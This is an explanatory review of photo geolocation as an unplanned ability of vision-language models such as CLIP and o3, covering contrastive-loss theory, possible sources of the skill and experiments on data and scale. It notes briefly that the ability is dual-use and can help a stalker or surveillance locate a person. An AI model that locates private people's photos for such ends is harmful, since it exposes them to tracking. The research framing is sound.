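# Photo geolocation as an unplanned capability of general-purpose AI models

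## What photo geolocation is and what "unplanned" means

Photo geolocation means using what a photo shows, rather than location data stored in the file, to work out where it was taken. Investigators and players of online games do it by eye, and computer scientists have built dedicated systems for it since 2008. General-purpose AI models, trained on broad collections of images and text, can now do it too, although the developers who first reported the ability had not set out to build it.

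In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison photographed the view from an outdoor bar near his home in El Granada, a small town on the California coast, and asked o3, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, to guess the location. The photo showed a bit of road, a house with a white picket fence, two parked vehicles and some hills under cloud. *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) reports that o3 spent almost seven minutes running short programs to crop and enlarge parts of the image. It then cited a Californian-style licence plate, poppies, an olive tree, low pastel cottages and the shape of the hills as evidence for its first guess, Cambria, which is about 200 miles away. It also gave a second guess in case the first was wrong, and correctly named the area of Half Moon Bay and El Granada.

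Phones and cameras often store GPS coordinates in the image file as EXIF data. Software that reads those coordinates infers nothing from the picture, and anyone can defeat it by deleting them. Willison doubts that o3 read them here, because a model that had the coordinates would hardly have named Cambria first, and o3 could still locate screenshots, which drop the EXIF data. He later found that ChatGPT was giving o3 his approximate location, which weakens the El Granada photo as evidence. His follow-up photos from rural Madagascar and urban Buenos Aires are better evidence, because he took them thousands of miles from home and stripped their EXIF data, and o3 still gave convincing answers. In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Willison (2025) also relays a test by Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a browser game in which people guess the location of Google Street View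 images. Patterson planted false coordinates in the files. When he told o3 to read them, it rejected a position in suburban Bangkok because the photo plainly showed Andean coffee country.

Reverse image search is a separate method that compares a photo with pictures already on the web and returns the closest matches, so it depends on someone having posted the same view. The usual tool is Google Lens, and GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes how the investigative group Bellingcat compared chatbots with Google Lens on the same photos. A chatbot with web access can combine search with inference, so testers have to turn search off to measure the model's own knowledge.

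### Systems built for the task

Earlier photo geolocation systems were built specifically for the task. Im2GPS, from 2008, compared a new photo with some 6.5 million geotagged Flickr photos (photos with coordinates attached) and returned the location of the closest match. Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016), in *PlaNet*, replaced the lookup with a neural network. They gathered 126 million geotagged photos from the web and divided the globe into 26,263 cells, small where photos are plentiful and large where they are scarce. The network was trained to predict which cell each photo came from. It returns a probability for every cell, so for a picture of a fjord it can assign some probability to Norway and some to New Zealand. Its labels and outputs are all locations, and training penalises only wrong locations.

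Work of this kind also established how researchers measure accuracy. Median error is the distance from the true location within which half of a model's guesses fall, so a few guesses on the wrong continent barely change it. Threshold accuracy is the share of guesses that fall within a fixed distance of the true location. Weyand and colleagues count a guess within 1 km as correct at street level, within 750 km at country level and within 2,500 km at continent level. On 2.3 million Flickr photos, most with little or no clue to their location, PlaNet reached 3.6%, 28.4% and 48.0% at those three levels. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, since the Cambria guess, roughly 320 km out, fails at street level but passes at country level. More recently, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a median error of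 37.0 km for the company's general-purpose model Mythos Preview, with no search, metadata or tools.

### Two designs for general-purpose models

The general-purpose models discussed here are vision-language models, which developers train on images and text together. They can match images with text or answer questions about an image, and they come in two main designs.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known example of the contrastive design. CLIP has two networks and no map cells. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. The training data are 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. At every step the model receives a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the similarity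 of every image to every text, giving N × N values. Training raises the N values for true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. OpenAI used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones.

A user can put a question to a model like this without retraining it, by writing out the possible answers. For location, these might be a couple of hundred short sentences, each naming a country. The text encoder converts each sentence, the image encoder converts the photo, and the model compares the results. If s(k) is the scaled similarity between the photo and the sentence for country k, the probability of that country is exp(s(k)) divided by the sum of exp(s(j)) over all the countries j on the list. The model's answer is the country with the highest probability.

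This is zero-shot use, which means performing a task without training on labelled examples of it. In computer vision the term had usually meant recognising kinds of object absent from training, but Radford and colleagues extended it to whole datasets the model had not trained on. CLIP's training data almost certainly included pictures of Lisbon with the word "Lisbon" in the caption. Its geolocation results still count as zero-shot because it was not trained to predict the labels in a set of photos labelled by location.

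A contrastive model can only pick from the list it receives. Chatbots do not need a list because they use a generative design, in which an image encoder feeds a language model that writes the answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a simple public version, LLaVA. It multiplies the output of CLIP's image encoder by a trained matrix, which turns the picture into a series of vectors the same size as those that represent words. The language model then processes these vectors together with the user's question.

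*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how LLaVA is trained in two stages. In the first, only the connecting piece learns, from captioned images. In the second, the connecting piece and part of the language model learn from examples of instructions and good responses, many of them written by GPT-4. CLIP's encoder doesn't change in either stage, so the language model can still use whatever the encoder learned about how places look, presumably alongside what the language model learned from text about number plates and road signs. Commercial developers publish much less about their designs, but LLaVA is a reasonable way to picture a model like o3.

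A user needs no special skill to get a location out of a photo. The ability is dual-use, because the same guess that helps a reporter check where a picture was taken can help a stalker find a house. Anthropic discusses photo geolocation as part of "fixing" a target, the step in intelligence work that ties a person to a place and time. In 2021, Radford and colleagues listed it among the CLIP abilities that could be used in surveillance.

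### Four senses of "unplanned"

An unplanned capability is one that a model gains even though its developers did not choose data, objectives or tests to produce it. People who call photo geolocation unplanned may be making any of four claims, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying another.

One claim is that location was not a training objective, meaning that the model was never scored on getting a location right. This is true of CLIP, which was scored only on matching images with texts, but not of PlaNet, which was trained to predict locations. Some of CLIP's texts name places, though, and recognising the place helps with the match, so the objective can reward geolocation indirectly.

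A capability can also be unplanned in the sense that nobody selected the training data for it. CLIP is a subtler case. To build its training set, OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and the team added, among other things, the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Cities and monuments are popular subjects for articles, so the list very probably contained many place names. These were included because the team wanted as broad a range of visual concepts as possible, and nothing in the paper suggests an interest in geography as such.

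PIGEON, a specialised system from Stanford, shows that training data can teach a model geolocation even when the training objective is general. Haas, Skreta and colleagues, in *PIGEON*, started from CLIP and continued its contrastive training with captions they had generated, which gave the region where the photo was taken, its climate or the side of the road on which people drive. The objective at that stage was still to match images with texts, but the captions made it geolocation training. The researchers then trained the system to predict map cells. The finished version, whose skill came partly from CLIP and partly from this deliberate training, placed 40.4% of its guesses on Street View images within 25 km of the correct location.

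"Unplanned" can also mean that nobody predicted the ability, which can be true one year and false the next. CLIP's developers noticed the ability while they were developing the model, which suggests that they had not forecast it. They could predict fairly well how performance on their tests would rise with computing power, but that kind of forecast does not show which new tasks a model will manage. Radford and colleagues write that models like CLIP can have many capabilities that are "made clear only after testing for them". Since they published, anyone training a larger model on captioned web images has had good reason to expect geolocation. A developer can still foresee the ability without trying to produce it.

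Finally, "unplanned" may mean that the developer did not test for the ability before release. CLIP's geolocation ability was not unplanned in this sense, because its developers built a test named Country211, with 100 test photos from each of 211 countries and territories, and published the results. Test results can also influence which design developers choose. Radford and colleagues concede that they repeatedly consulted validation results while developing CLIP, and that their main collection of 27 datasets, which includes Country211, is "co-adapted" with the model. If a design change raised the geolocation score, that may have counted slightly in its favour. Such selection cannot explain where the ability came from, though, because the developers noticed the ability before they built the test to measure it.

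CLIP's geolocation ability was unplanned in the sense that neither the training objective nor the data was chosen to produce it. Apparently nobody predicted it either, but it was still tested. Conversely, a company could deliberately train a chatbot on geolocation and publish nothing about it, and the ability would look unplanned to outsiders.

### What outsiders cannot check

The main difficulty with calling the ability unplanned in recent models is that outsiders know little about the training data. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, grades what OpenAI has disclosed about o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The first 20 questions concern training data, and OpenAI scores on only one of them, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. Otherwise, OpenAI says only that the data include public material from the internet,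 material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It does not disclose which sources it licenses, what instructions it gives to human trainers or how the data divide by subject. The data could include a licensed archive of geotagged photos or several thousand rounds of GeoGuessr and still fit that description.

Training a model on geolocation would not be strange, because a computer can calculate the distance between a guess and the true location. This makes the task convenient for reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and an automatic score steers its further training. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Gonzalez (2026) presents an interactive geolocation test and points out that its checkable rewards can also support training. There is no public evidence that the developer of any leading chatbot has done this, but it can't be ruled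 out.

Expert opinion provides only limited evidence about whether the capability was unplanned. James Hays, who built Im2GPS and has worked on the problem for almost 20 years, told Georgia Tech (2026) that vision-language models are good at geolocation "even when they're not trained to be good at it". But as an academic, he cannot inspect the training data of closed models. Anthropic can inspect its own, and it attributes the large jump in geolocation ability from its Opus 5 model to the Mythos models to better world knowledge and vision. That explanation suggests general progress, but it does not rule out geolocation exercises in the training.

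The claim that the capability was unplanned is best supported for the early models. OpenAI published CLIP's training objective and explained how it collected the data, and *G^3* (2022), a geolocation paper that used CLIP as a component, describes it as "not trained specifically for the geolocation task". But OpenAI only described the 400 million training pairs and did not release them. For o3 and later models, a reasonable guess is that general training carried forward an ability that already existed in 2021. Only the developers know how much deliberate geolocation training has added since then.

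## Why learning from captioned web images teaches location

OpenAI trained CLIP only to match photos with their captions, but many captions name places. Because OpenAI published the loss, anyone can work out that an ideal model would have to learn a good deal of geography from such data. The same reasoning applies, with some changes, to chatbots that write their answers.

### The contrastive loss

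A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on a batch of examples, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. Suppose a batch holds N photos, x₁ to x_N, and their N texts, y₁ to y_N. Call the image encoder's list of numbers for a photo f(x) and the text encoder's list for a text h(y), both rescaled to length 1. Its score for a photo and a text is

s(x, y) = f(x) · h(y) / τ

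The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, which gives a value between −1 and 1. The temperature τ is a small positive number that stretches this range, and the model learns it along with everything else. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01, so CLIP's scores stay between −100 and 100. The loss for the batch is

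L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ { ln [exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xᵢ, yₖ)] + ln [exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xₖ, yᵢ)] }

Here i runs over the N true pairs, and k runs over all the candidates the model chooses between. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text for photo i, and the second is the probability it gives to the right photo for text i. The natural logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so the minus sign turns it into a penalty. Dividing by 2N averages over the pairs and the two directions.

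A model that assigns equal probability to all 32,768 captions in a CLIP batch has a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. Suppose a photo shows a street market in Hanoi, its caption says so, and 100 captions in the batch are about street markets. A model that recognises only a street market can reduce its loss for choosing this photo's caption to about ln 100, or 4.6. If it also recognises that the market is in Vietnam, and only two of the captions fit, the loss can fall to about ln 2, or 0.7. The counts of 100 and two are invented, but they show how the loss can reward a model for recognising a country even though it isn't explicitly trained to do so.

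### The ideal score

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked out which score makes this kind of loss as small as possible. Take one photo x and N texts. One of the texts is the photo's own caption, so it comes from p(y | x), the distribution of captions for such a photo. The others come from p(y), the distribution of captions in general. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that text i is the true one:

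P(text i is the true one) = [p(yᵢ | x) / p(yᵢ)] / Σₖ [p(yₖ | x) / p(yₖ)]

The model's own probability for text i is exp s(x, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(x, yₖ). The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and they do if exp s(x, y) is proportional to p(y | x) / p(y). Taking logarithms gives the ideal score:

s*(x, y) = ln p(y | x) − ln p(y) + constant

The ideal score does not depend on the batch size N. If the loss only involved choosing the right text for each photo, the constant could differ from photo to photo, because adding the same amount to every text's score for a photo leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss also involves choosing the right photo for each text, so the constant must be the same for every photo. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states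 this result for the two-way loss that CLIP uses.

Statisticians call the difference between the two logarithms pointwise mutual information. It measures how much the photo raises or lowers the chance of a text, relative to how common the text is overall. If 0.1% of all captions mention Lisbon but 10% of the captions for photos like this one do, the ratio is 100 and the score is ln 100, or 4.6, plus the constant. A stock phrase that is equally common with every photo has a ratio of 1, so its score is just the constant, however common the phrase is.

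### From captions to places

When the text is a sentence that names country k, rearranging the ideal score shows that the probability of a photo's caption naming that country is proportional to the country's overall share of captions multiplied by exp s*(x, k). A model that minimises the loss must therefore encode how likely each place name is, given the image. If its image encoder discarded whatever distinguishes photos taken in Peru from those taken in Nepal, the model could not score both countries correctly, and its loss would be higher than necessary.

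The zero-shot method does not multiply by the country's share, so it in effect treats all countries as equally common. This suits a test with the same number of photos from each country better than it suits a random photo from the web.

Strictly, the model learns which places captions name, which can differ from where people took the photos. Uesaka and colleagues prove that a classifier built from text prompts comes close to the best possible one if two conditions hold. Given the photo, the probability of a label's prompts must be proportional to the probability of the label, and the choice among a label's prompts must not depend on the photo. They argue that stock phrases such as "a photo of a dog" roughly meet both conditions. The first condition looks doubtful for places. Someone who posts a picture of Machu Picchu will probably mention Peru, but someone who posts a picture of a kitchen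 in Lima probably won't. A photo of a Peruvian restaurant in London might also score well for Peru.

In discussing how CLIP recognises actions in videos, Radford and colleagues remark that captions are likely to teach a model proper nouns, verbs and adjectives as well as common nouns. ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photos on which researchers had trained most earlier image models, sorts its photos into 1,000 categories labelled only with common nouns. A model trained on such labels has to identify a church in Oaxaca and a church in Bergen only as churches, so it can ignore the differences between them without making more errors. If the captions say "Oaxaca" and "Bergen", those differences help the model match each photo to its caption.

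When CLIP's developers used the model's own similarity measure to look for duplicate images, the search repeatedly returned pictures of different objects that people would describe in the same words, such as two flowers of one species. The image encoder had apparently kept the distinctions found in captions and dropped many others.

### Models that predict the next word

A generative model receives a photo and the beginning of a caption, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. For a caption with words w₁ to w_T, the loss is

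L = −Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, x)

These logarithms sum to the logarithm of the whole caption's probability, so the ideal model reproduces p(y | x). After "a street market in", it gives each place name its actual probability in captions of such photos.

The two ideals differ only by the term ln p(y). *IG Captioner* (2023) describes how to convert the generative score into the contrastive one by estimating ln p(y) with a language model trained on captions alone and subtracting it from the captioning model's score. For geolocation, the difference matters most when the photo is ambiguous. Suppose the visible evidence favours Uruguay over the United States by ten to one, but captions name American places 50 times as often as Uruguayan ones. A generative model that matches its training data will give the United States five times the probability of Uruguay, while the ideal contrastive score will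 still be higher for Uruguay. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) suggests correcting for this by reweighting each text by how common it is in the test data compared with the training data.

Chatbots have a second source of geography, because developers train their language models on huge amounts of text without pictures. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, summarise earlier findings that a simple linear formula can recover the coordinates of named places from a language model's internal activity. Text also contains the sort of fact that GeoGuessr players memorise, such as which countries drive on the left. If c stands for a clue, the model can in principle combine the two sources like this:

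p(place | photo) ≈ Σ_c p(place | c) × p(c | photo)

Captioned images teach a model to recognize what a photo shows, and plain text can teach it where such things occur, so no training caption has to contain both. In an example from *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the words "KHUSUS INAP" and "KELUAR" in a photo and narrowed the location to Indonesia or Malaysia. "Keluar" means "exit" in both countries' national languages, which a model can learn from text alone.

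Wongso and colleagues conclude that models that choose among fixed labels know a lot about named places but struggle to use coordinates. They gave such models the coordinates of everyday photos, written out as text, and asked what the photos showed. The coordinates barely helped, raising one model's accuracy from 62.0% to 62.6%. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the models' geographic knowledge came from captions and articles, where places usually appear by name.

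### Combining clues

Most photos contain no single decisive clue. Suppose that a photo could come from any of 200 countries with equal probability, so that the odds on one particular country are 1 to 199. The photo shows a type of roadside post that is 20 times as likely to appear in a photo from that country as in one from any other. A number plate favours the same country by a factor of 10, and the shape of the roofs by a factor of 8. If the clues are independent, the factors multiply:

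20 × 10 × 8 = 1,600

The odds become 1,600 to 199, or a probability of about 89%. The post alone gives about 9%, and the post and plate together give about 50%. Without the post, which is the strongest clue, the other two give odds of 80 to 199, or about 29%. A model can therefore reach fairly high confidence in a country from clues that are each unconvincing alone, and hiding one clue can be enough to remove that confidence.

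Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, and CLIP's score is already a sum of products on a logarithmic scale. If different parts of the list f(x) respond to the post, the plate and the roofs, the dot product can add up the evidence without a separate reasoning step. Finding out whether trained models work this way requires studying their internals.

Wongso and colleagues use the same multiplication in reverse, to identify what a photo shows when its location is known. They treat the image and the location as independent evidence about the label and multiply the two probabilities. On one set of species photos, where habitat helps identify the species, adding location raised a conventional classifier's accuracy from 60.2% to 73.5%. On everyday photos, accuracy rose only from 50.1% to 51.2%.

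Independence here means that, within any one country, seeing one clue does not make another more or less likely. Real clues are often not independent. A road authority may install the post and issue the plate under the same regulations, and a second shop sign in the same language adds little evidence to the first. If the plate adds nothing once the model has seen the post, the correct factor is 20 × 8 = 160, which gives a probability of about 45%. A model that counts the same evidence twice will be overconfident, in this case giving 89%.

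The example also assumes that each clue counts equally against all the other countries, but neighbouring countries tend to share roofs, plants and road signs. If three neighbours fit all three clues just as well, each of the four countries has a probability of about 24%. Sometimes a combination of common clues leaves only a few countries. Many countries drive on the left and several use Portuguese, but a photo showing both probably comes from Mozambique, East Timor or Macau.

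### Rival explanations

Three other explanations could account for some or all of the ability: the model may have memorized near-identical photos, its developer may have trained it on geolocation without saying so, or it may search the web for the answer. These could all be true at once, along with the caption explanation, but they lead to different predictions.

Recall of training photos is the hardest to separate from what captions teach. The ideal score minimises average loss over all photos of the kind found on the web, but training lowers the loss on a finite set of pairs, which a large enough model could do by memorising which caption belongs to which photo. Radford and colleagues did not consider such overfitting a major concern with 400 million pairs, although CLIP trained on the whole set 32 times.

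If models located photos mainly by recalling training images, their accuracy should fall sharply on photos that nobody had published before training. Their wrong guesses should have little to do with how a place looks, and covering a road sign should make little difference as long as the rest of the scene still matches the remembered picture. If models instead learned from captions which visual clues go with which places, they should succeed on new photos with familiar clues, confuse places that look alike, and become much less confident when a strong clue is removed. Tests on famous landmarks cannot separate these explanations, because recognising the Eiffel Tower is consistent with both.

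Some of the mistakes look like wrong inferences. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports that o3 placed a scene from Luxembourg in Germany and that Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Mexican inlet in Florida, citing vague features such as a sandy shoreline. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the wrong locations plausibly resemble the right ones. CLIP was also surprisingly bad at matching some copies of the same picture after different resizing methods had altered fine textures such as fur, which is some evidence against the idea that it looks up stored photos one by one.

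*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) tested recall more directly. The researchers measured how well a simple formula could read location from models' internal activity, then repeated the test without the photos whose captions mentioned coordinates or countries. The results hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the models were just repeating captions they had seen with the test photos, though they could still have seen other pictures of the same places. *GEO-Detective* (2025), which describes a geolocation agent, says that its main test photos may have been in the training data. It adds a newer set, but that set covers only six American cities. Tests on unpublished photos are better evidence.

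If a model had undisclosed geolocation training, its geolocation accuracy should jump between two versions without a similar gain on other visual tasks, and it should be highest on the type of image used for the training, probably Street View. If the ability comes from captions, accuracy should improve gradually alongside general vision and knowledge, and be highest for places that captions name often.

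Published systems show how a model can be deliberately trained to geolocate photos. In *Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization*, Haas, Alberti and Skreta (2023) gave CLIP the same kind of extra contrastive training as PIGEON, using 1.1 million Street View images and generated captions that named the town, region and country. They also cite an earlier attempt to fine-tune a classifier on CLIP's image features, which did worse than plain CLIP on photos unlike its training set. Similarly uneven results in a chatbot would suggest deliberate training, but their absence would not rule it out, since a developer could mix geolocation exercises into much broader training. *GRE Suite* (2025) describes a method for training vision-language models on worked examples of geolocation reasoning, followed by two stages of reinforcement learning.

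Web search is the easiest of the three explanations to test. If the model depends on search, its accuracy should fall sharply when testers switch search off, and should vary with what the search engine has indexed. If the ability comes from training on captioned images, much of it should remain without search. Search cannot explain the ability of CLIP, which has no tools, or Mythos Preview's accuracy with search switched off. It may well explain part of what users see in chatbots, and *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes Gemini's performance to both pretraining knowledge and external tools.

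### Limits of the argument

This explanation depends on captions that name places, and many captions do not. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find locations in English captions from three large public datasets, covering 20 common subjects such as houses, roads and beaches. Between 55% and 58% of the captions gave no location. In Re-LAION2B-en, the largest of the three datasets, the share was about 20% for flags, 37% for houses, 67% for cars and 85% for living rooms. If models learn location from captions, they should learn less about where living rooms are than about where hotels are, even if the rooms contain equally good clues.

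In the same dataset, 15 countries account for 77.2% of the captions that name places. Across the three datasets, African countries account for only 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. The distribution is different for captions in other languages, with South America's share rising to 26.4% in Spanish. A caption's language may also be a location signal, because recognising Greece helps a model match photos with Greek captions even when the text never mentions the country.

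Even if only one in ten of CLIP's 400 million captions named a place, that would be 40 million examples, about a third of the number of geotagged photos used to train PlaNet. Developers can reduce that number by replacing web captions with machine-written ones, which may describe a "busy street" without naming the city. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes efforts to carry specific names over from the original text. Without such efforts, models should learn less about places from captions.

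Locatelli and colleagues found some location information even in models trained on images alone, though less than in models trained with text. Landscapes and buildings differ between regions, so a model that learns to represent them well will pick up some geography even without place names.

No real model reaches the ideal scores exactly. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that lists of d numbers cannot reproduce these scores exactly if the table of scores has a rank above d + 1, meaning it contains more independent patterns than the lists can hold. The resulting error may do little harm. Uesaka and colleagues show that if a model's scores are all within Δ of the ideal, the resulting classifier's loss is within 2Δ of the loss the ideal scores would give. They do not show how small Δ will be for a particular model.

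The theory also doesn't predict how much data or how large a model is needed to learn location. Learning location accounts for only a small part of the possible reduction in loss. If a tenth of captions named one of 200 equally common countries, perfect knowledge of the country would lower the average loss by at most 0.1 × ln 200, or about 0.5, from a starting point of 10.4. A small model might reduce its loss faster by learning to recognise dogs and cars.

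Two objectives can also reward the same knowledge, yet a model may learn it much faster with one than with the other. OpenAI first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of captions. That model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted which words occurred, regardless of order. Switching the simpler model to the contrastive loss made it another four times as efficient. Researchers have to train models to discover that roughly twelvefold gap, or the point at which a model starts to tell Peru from Bolivia, because the formulas predict neither.

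## Experiments that vary training data and model size

Researchers can investigate what produces geolocation ability by training several models that differ in one respect and testing them all on the same photos. They have varied the size of the model, the number of captioned images, the languages of the captions, and whether the model is trained on captions at all. Scores published before 2025 are out of date because current models are far more accurate, but the differences within each experiment still show which factors affected accuracy.

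### Accuracy by model size

Radford and colleagues built CLIP's geolocation test, Country211, from YFCC100M, a public collection of about 100 million Flickr photos. They included the 211 countries and territories with at least 300 GPS-tagged photos, and took 200 photos from each for training classifiers and 100 for testing. Random guessing would score about 0.5%. A perfect score is probably impossible, because photos needed only coordinates to be eligible, and some, such as a close-up of a meal, can show nothing about the country.

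The team trained CLIP with image encoders of several sizes and two designs, all on the same 400 million image-text pairs. ResNets, the older design, slide small filters across the picture. Vision Transformers (ViTs) cut the picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The ResNets marked x4 and x16 use roughly four and 16 times the computing power of a standard ResNet-50.

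| Image encoder | Country211, zero-shot | Country211, trained classifier | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 16.9% | 26.6% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 20.2% | 30.3% | 65.8% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 24.0% | 34.8% | 70.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.3% | 33.3% | 68.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 32.7% | 42.9% | 75.3% |

Within each design, the larger encoder names countries more accurately. Geolocation also improves alongside recognition of ordinary objects in ImageNet, as one would expect if both come from the same general training.

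To train the classifier, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and fitted a simple formula to its output, using the 200 labelled photos per country. This added about ten points at every size, so the encoder's output contained more information about location than the zero-shot method could use. A tester who tried only zero-shot prompts would have underestimated what someone with about 42,000 labelled photos could do.

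Radford and colleagues fitted the same kind of classifier to other image models. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 common nouns reached 11.9% on Country211. A much larger network trained to predict hashtags on Instagram photos reached 18.5%. Models of that kind learned from as many as 3.5 billion photos, several times as many as CLIP, but the hashtags were ones related to ImageNet's categories. These models differ from CLIP in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a huge number of photos does not make up for labels that leave out places.

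### Two training sets of equal size

Radford and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-50 model separately on two datasets. One consisted of the roughly 15 million YFCC100M photos with English titles or descriptions. The other was a sample of the same size from OpenAI's web collection.

With a trained classifier, the Flickr model reached 23.1% on Country211 and the web model 17.3%. Country211 was one of the three tests, out of 27, on which training on Flickr photos helped most. The paper attributes such differences to each dataset having more of some subjects than others, and Flickr has many photos by travellers. The test photos also come from Flickr, so the Flickr model was trained on the same kind of picture and possibly on some of the same pictures.

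In zero-shot tests, however, the two models scored almost the same, at 5.2% and 5.3%. Those scores are ten times better than chance but far below the classifier scores. The Flickr model's encoder had evidently learned more about how countries look, but it was no better at matching photos to country names. Perhaps Flickr users write "Oaxaca" or "day three of our trip" more often than "Mexico", although the paper doesn't test this.

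The full web collection is about 27 times as large as these samples. A ResNet-50 trained on all of it reached 25.3% with a trained classifier, eight points above the model trained on the sample. Zero-shot accuracy seems to have risen more, since the slightly larger ResNet-101 scored 16.9% with the full collection, compared with about 5% for the small-data models. Learning to name the country apparently takes more captioned images than learning to tell countries apart.

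### Copies of test photos in the training data

CLIP's training data included the English part of YFCC100M, the source of the test photos, so the researchers could measure how much training on a test photo improved the model's performance.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, reports a search of the model's training data for copies of the test photos in 35 datasets. The search used a separate network trained to recognise altered copies, such as cropped, recompressed or recoloured versions, with a similarity threshold chosen by eye. Country211 had the highest share of test photos with a copy in the training data, at 21.5%. The median across the datasets was 2.2%.

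The researchers then compared CLIP's accuracy on all test photos with its accuracy on only those without a copy in the training data. Including the copied photos raised accuracy on Country211 by 0.2 points. Since these photos made up 21.5% of the test, CLIP must have been about 0.9 points more accurate on them than on the rest (0.2 / 0.215). If CLIP located photos by remembering them, the difference should have been far larger. The researchers also read the copies' captions, and many did not mention the location, so remembering those captions would not have helped.

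The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in the analysis. Nobody could check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. The copied photos may also have been harder or easier than the others for unrelated reasons. For example, in one video dataset, many supposed copies were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on them was about 20 points lower.

More importantly, the detector searched for copies of the same photo. If 500 tourists photograph one square from slightly different spots, CLIP could learn to recognise the square from 499 of the pictures, and the analysis would count the last one as new. The result is good evidence that CLIP wasn't recalling individual photos, but it provides little evidence about whether the model recalled specific places.

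### English-only and global data

Many developers train only on images with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects what a model learns about the rest of the world. The team trained SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP that learns to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, on three versions of a Google web dataset. One version kept only images with English captions, another kept images with captions in any language, and the third had the same images as the second with all captions machine-translated into English. Every model had the same design and processed 10 billion pairs, and the team trained three models on each version to check that differences were not due to chance.

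The experiment measured geolocation with a simple classifier fitted to the output of each model's image encoder, using at most 25 labelled photos per country. On GeoDE, for which people around the world photographed everyday objects, the English-only model named the right country 23.2% of the time and the multilingual model 37.1%. On Dollar Street, which shows household items in 63 countries, the scores were 24.4% and 30.1%.

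The English-only model did better on the standard benchmarks. It recognised 70.4% of ImageNet photos zero-shot, against 66.8% for the multilingual model. It scored 59.3%, against 55.8%, at finding the right caption for a photo in COCO, a popular set of captioned images. A developer who chose between the datasets by their ImageNet and COCO scores would have picked the one that produces worse geolocation, without knowing that the choice affected geolocation.

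The model trained on translated captions reached 36.5% on GeoDE, almost the same as the multilingual model, even though translation removes the clue to location that a caption's language gives. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the additional images and what their captions said. The experiment doesn't separate those two, because dropping a caption also drops its image.

Some of the English-only model's mistakes suggest that it learned how places look from a narrow set of examples. It misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. The models trained on global data identified both correctly.

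The data used late in training has a large effect. A model trained throughout on the translated global data identified 49.5% of landmarks from 84 countries. Replacing the last sixth of its training with English-only data lowered that score to 45.9% but raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.2% to 70.3%. Recognising landmarks is only one part of geolocation, but this suggests that a developer can accidentally weaken a model's geographic knowledge in the final stage of training while improving its score on a major benchmark.

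### From one billion to 100 billion pairs

*No Filter* changed which images a model sees. Other researchers have asked how much the number of examples matters. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often a concept occurs in the training data with how accurately models recognise it zero-shot. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

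Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same b points. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to a million, although the second step takes 100 times as many new images. Models did much worse on concepts that never occurred in the training data than on the rest.

The finding concerns visual concepts in general. If it also holds for countries, a country named in captions 1,000 times less often than France would be 3b points behind France. As datasets grow, models would keep getting better at recognizing small and rarely photographed countries long after they had stopped improving on common subjects such as dogs.

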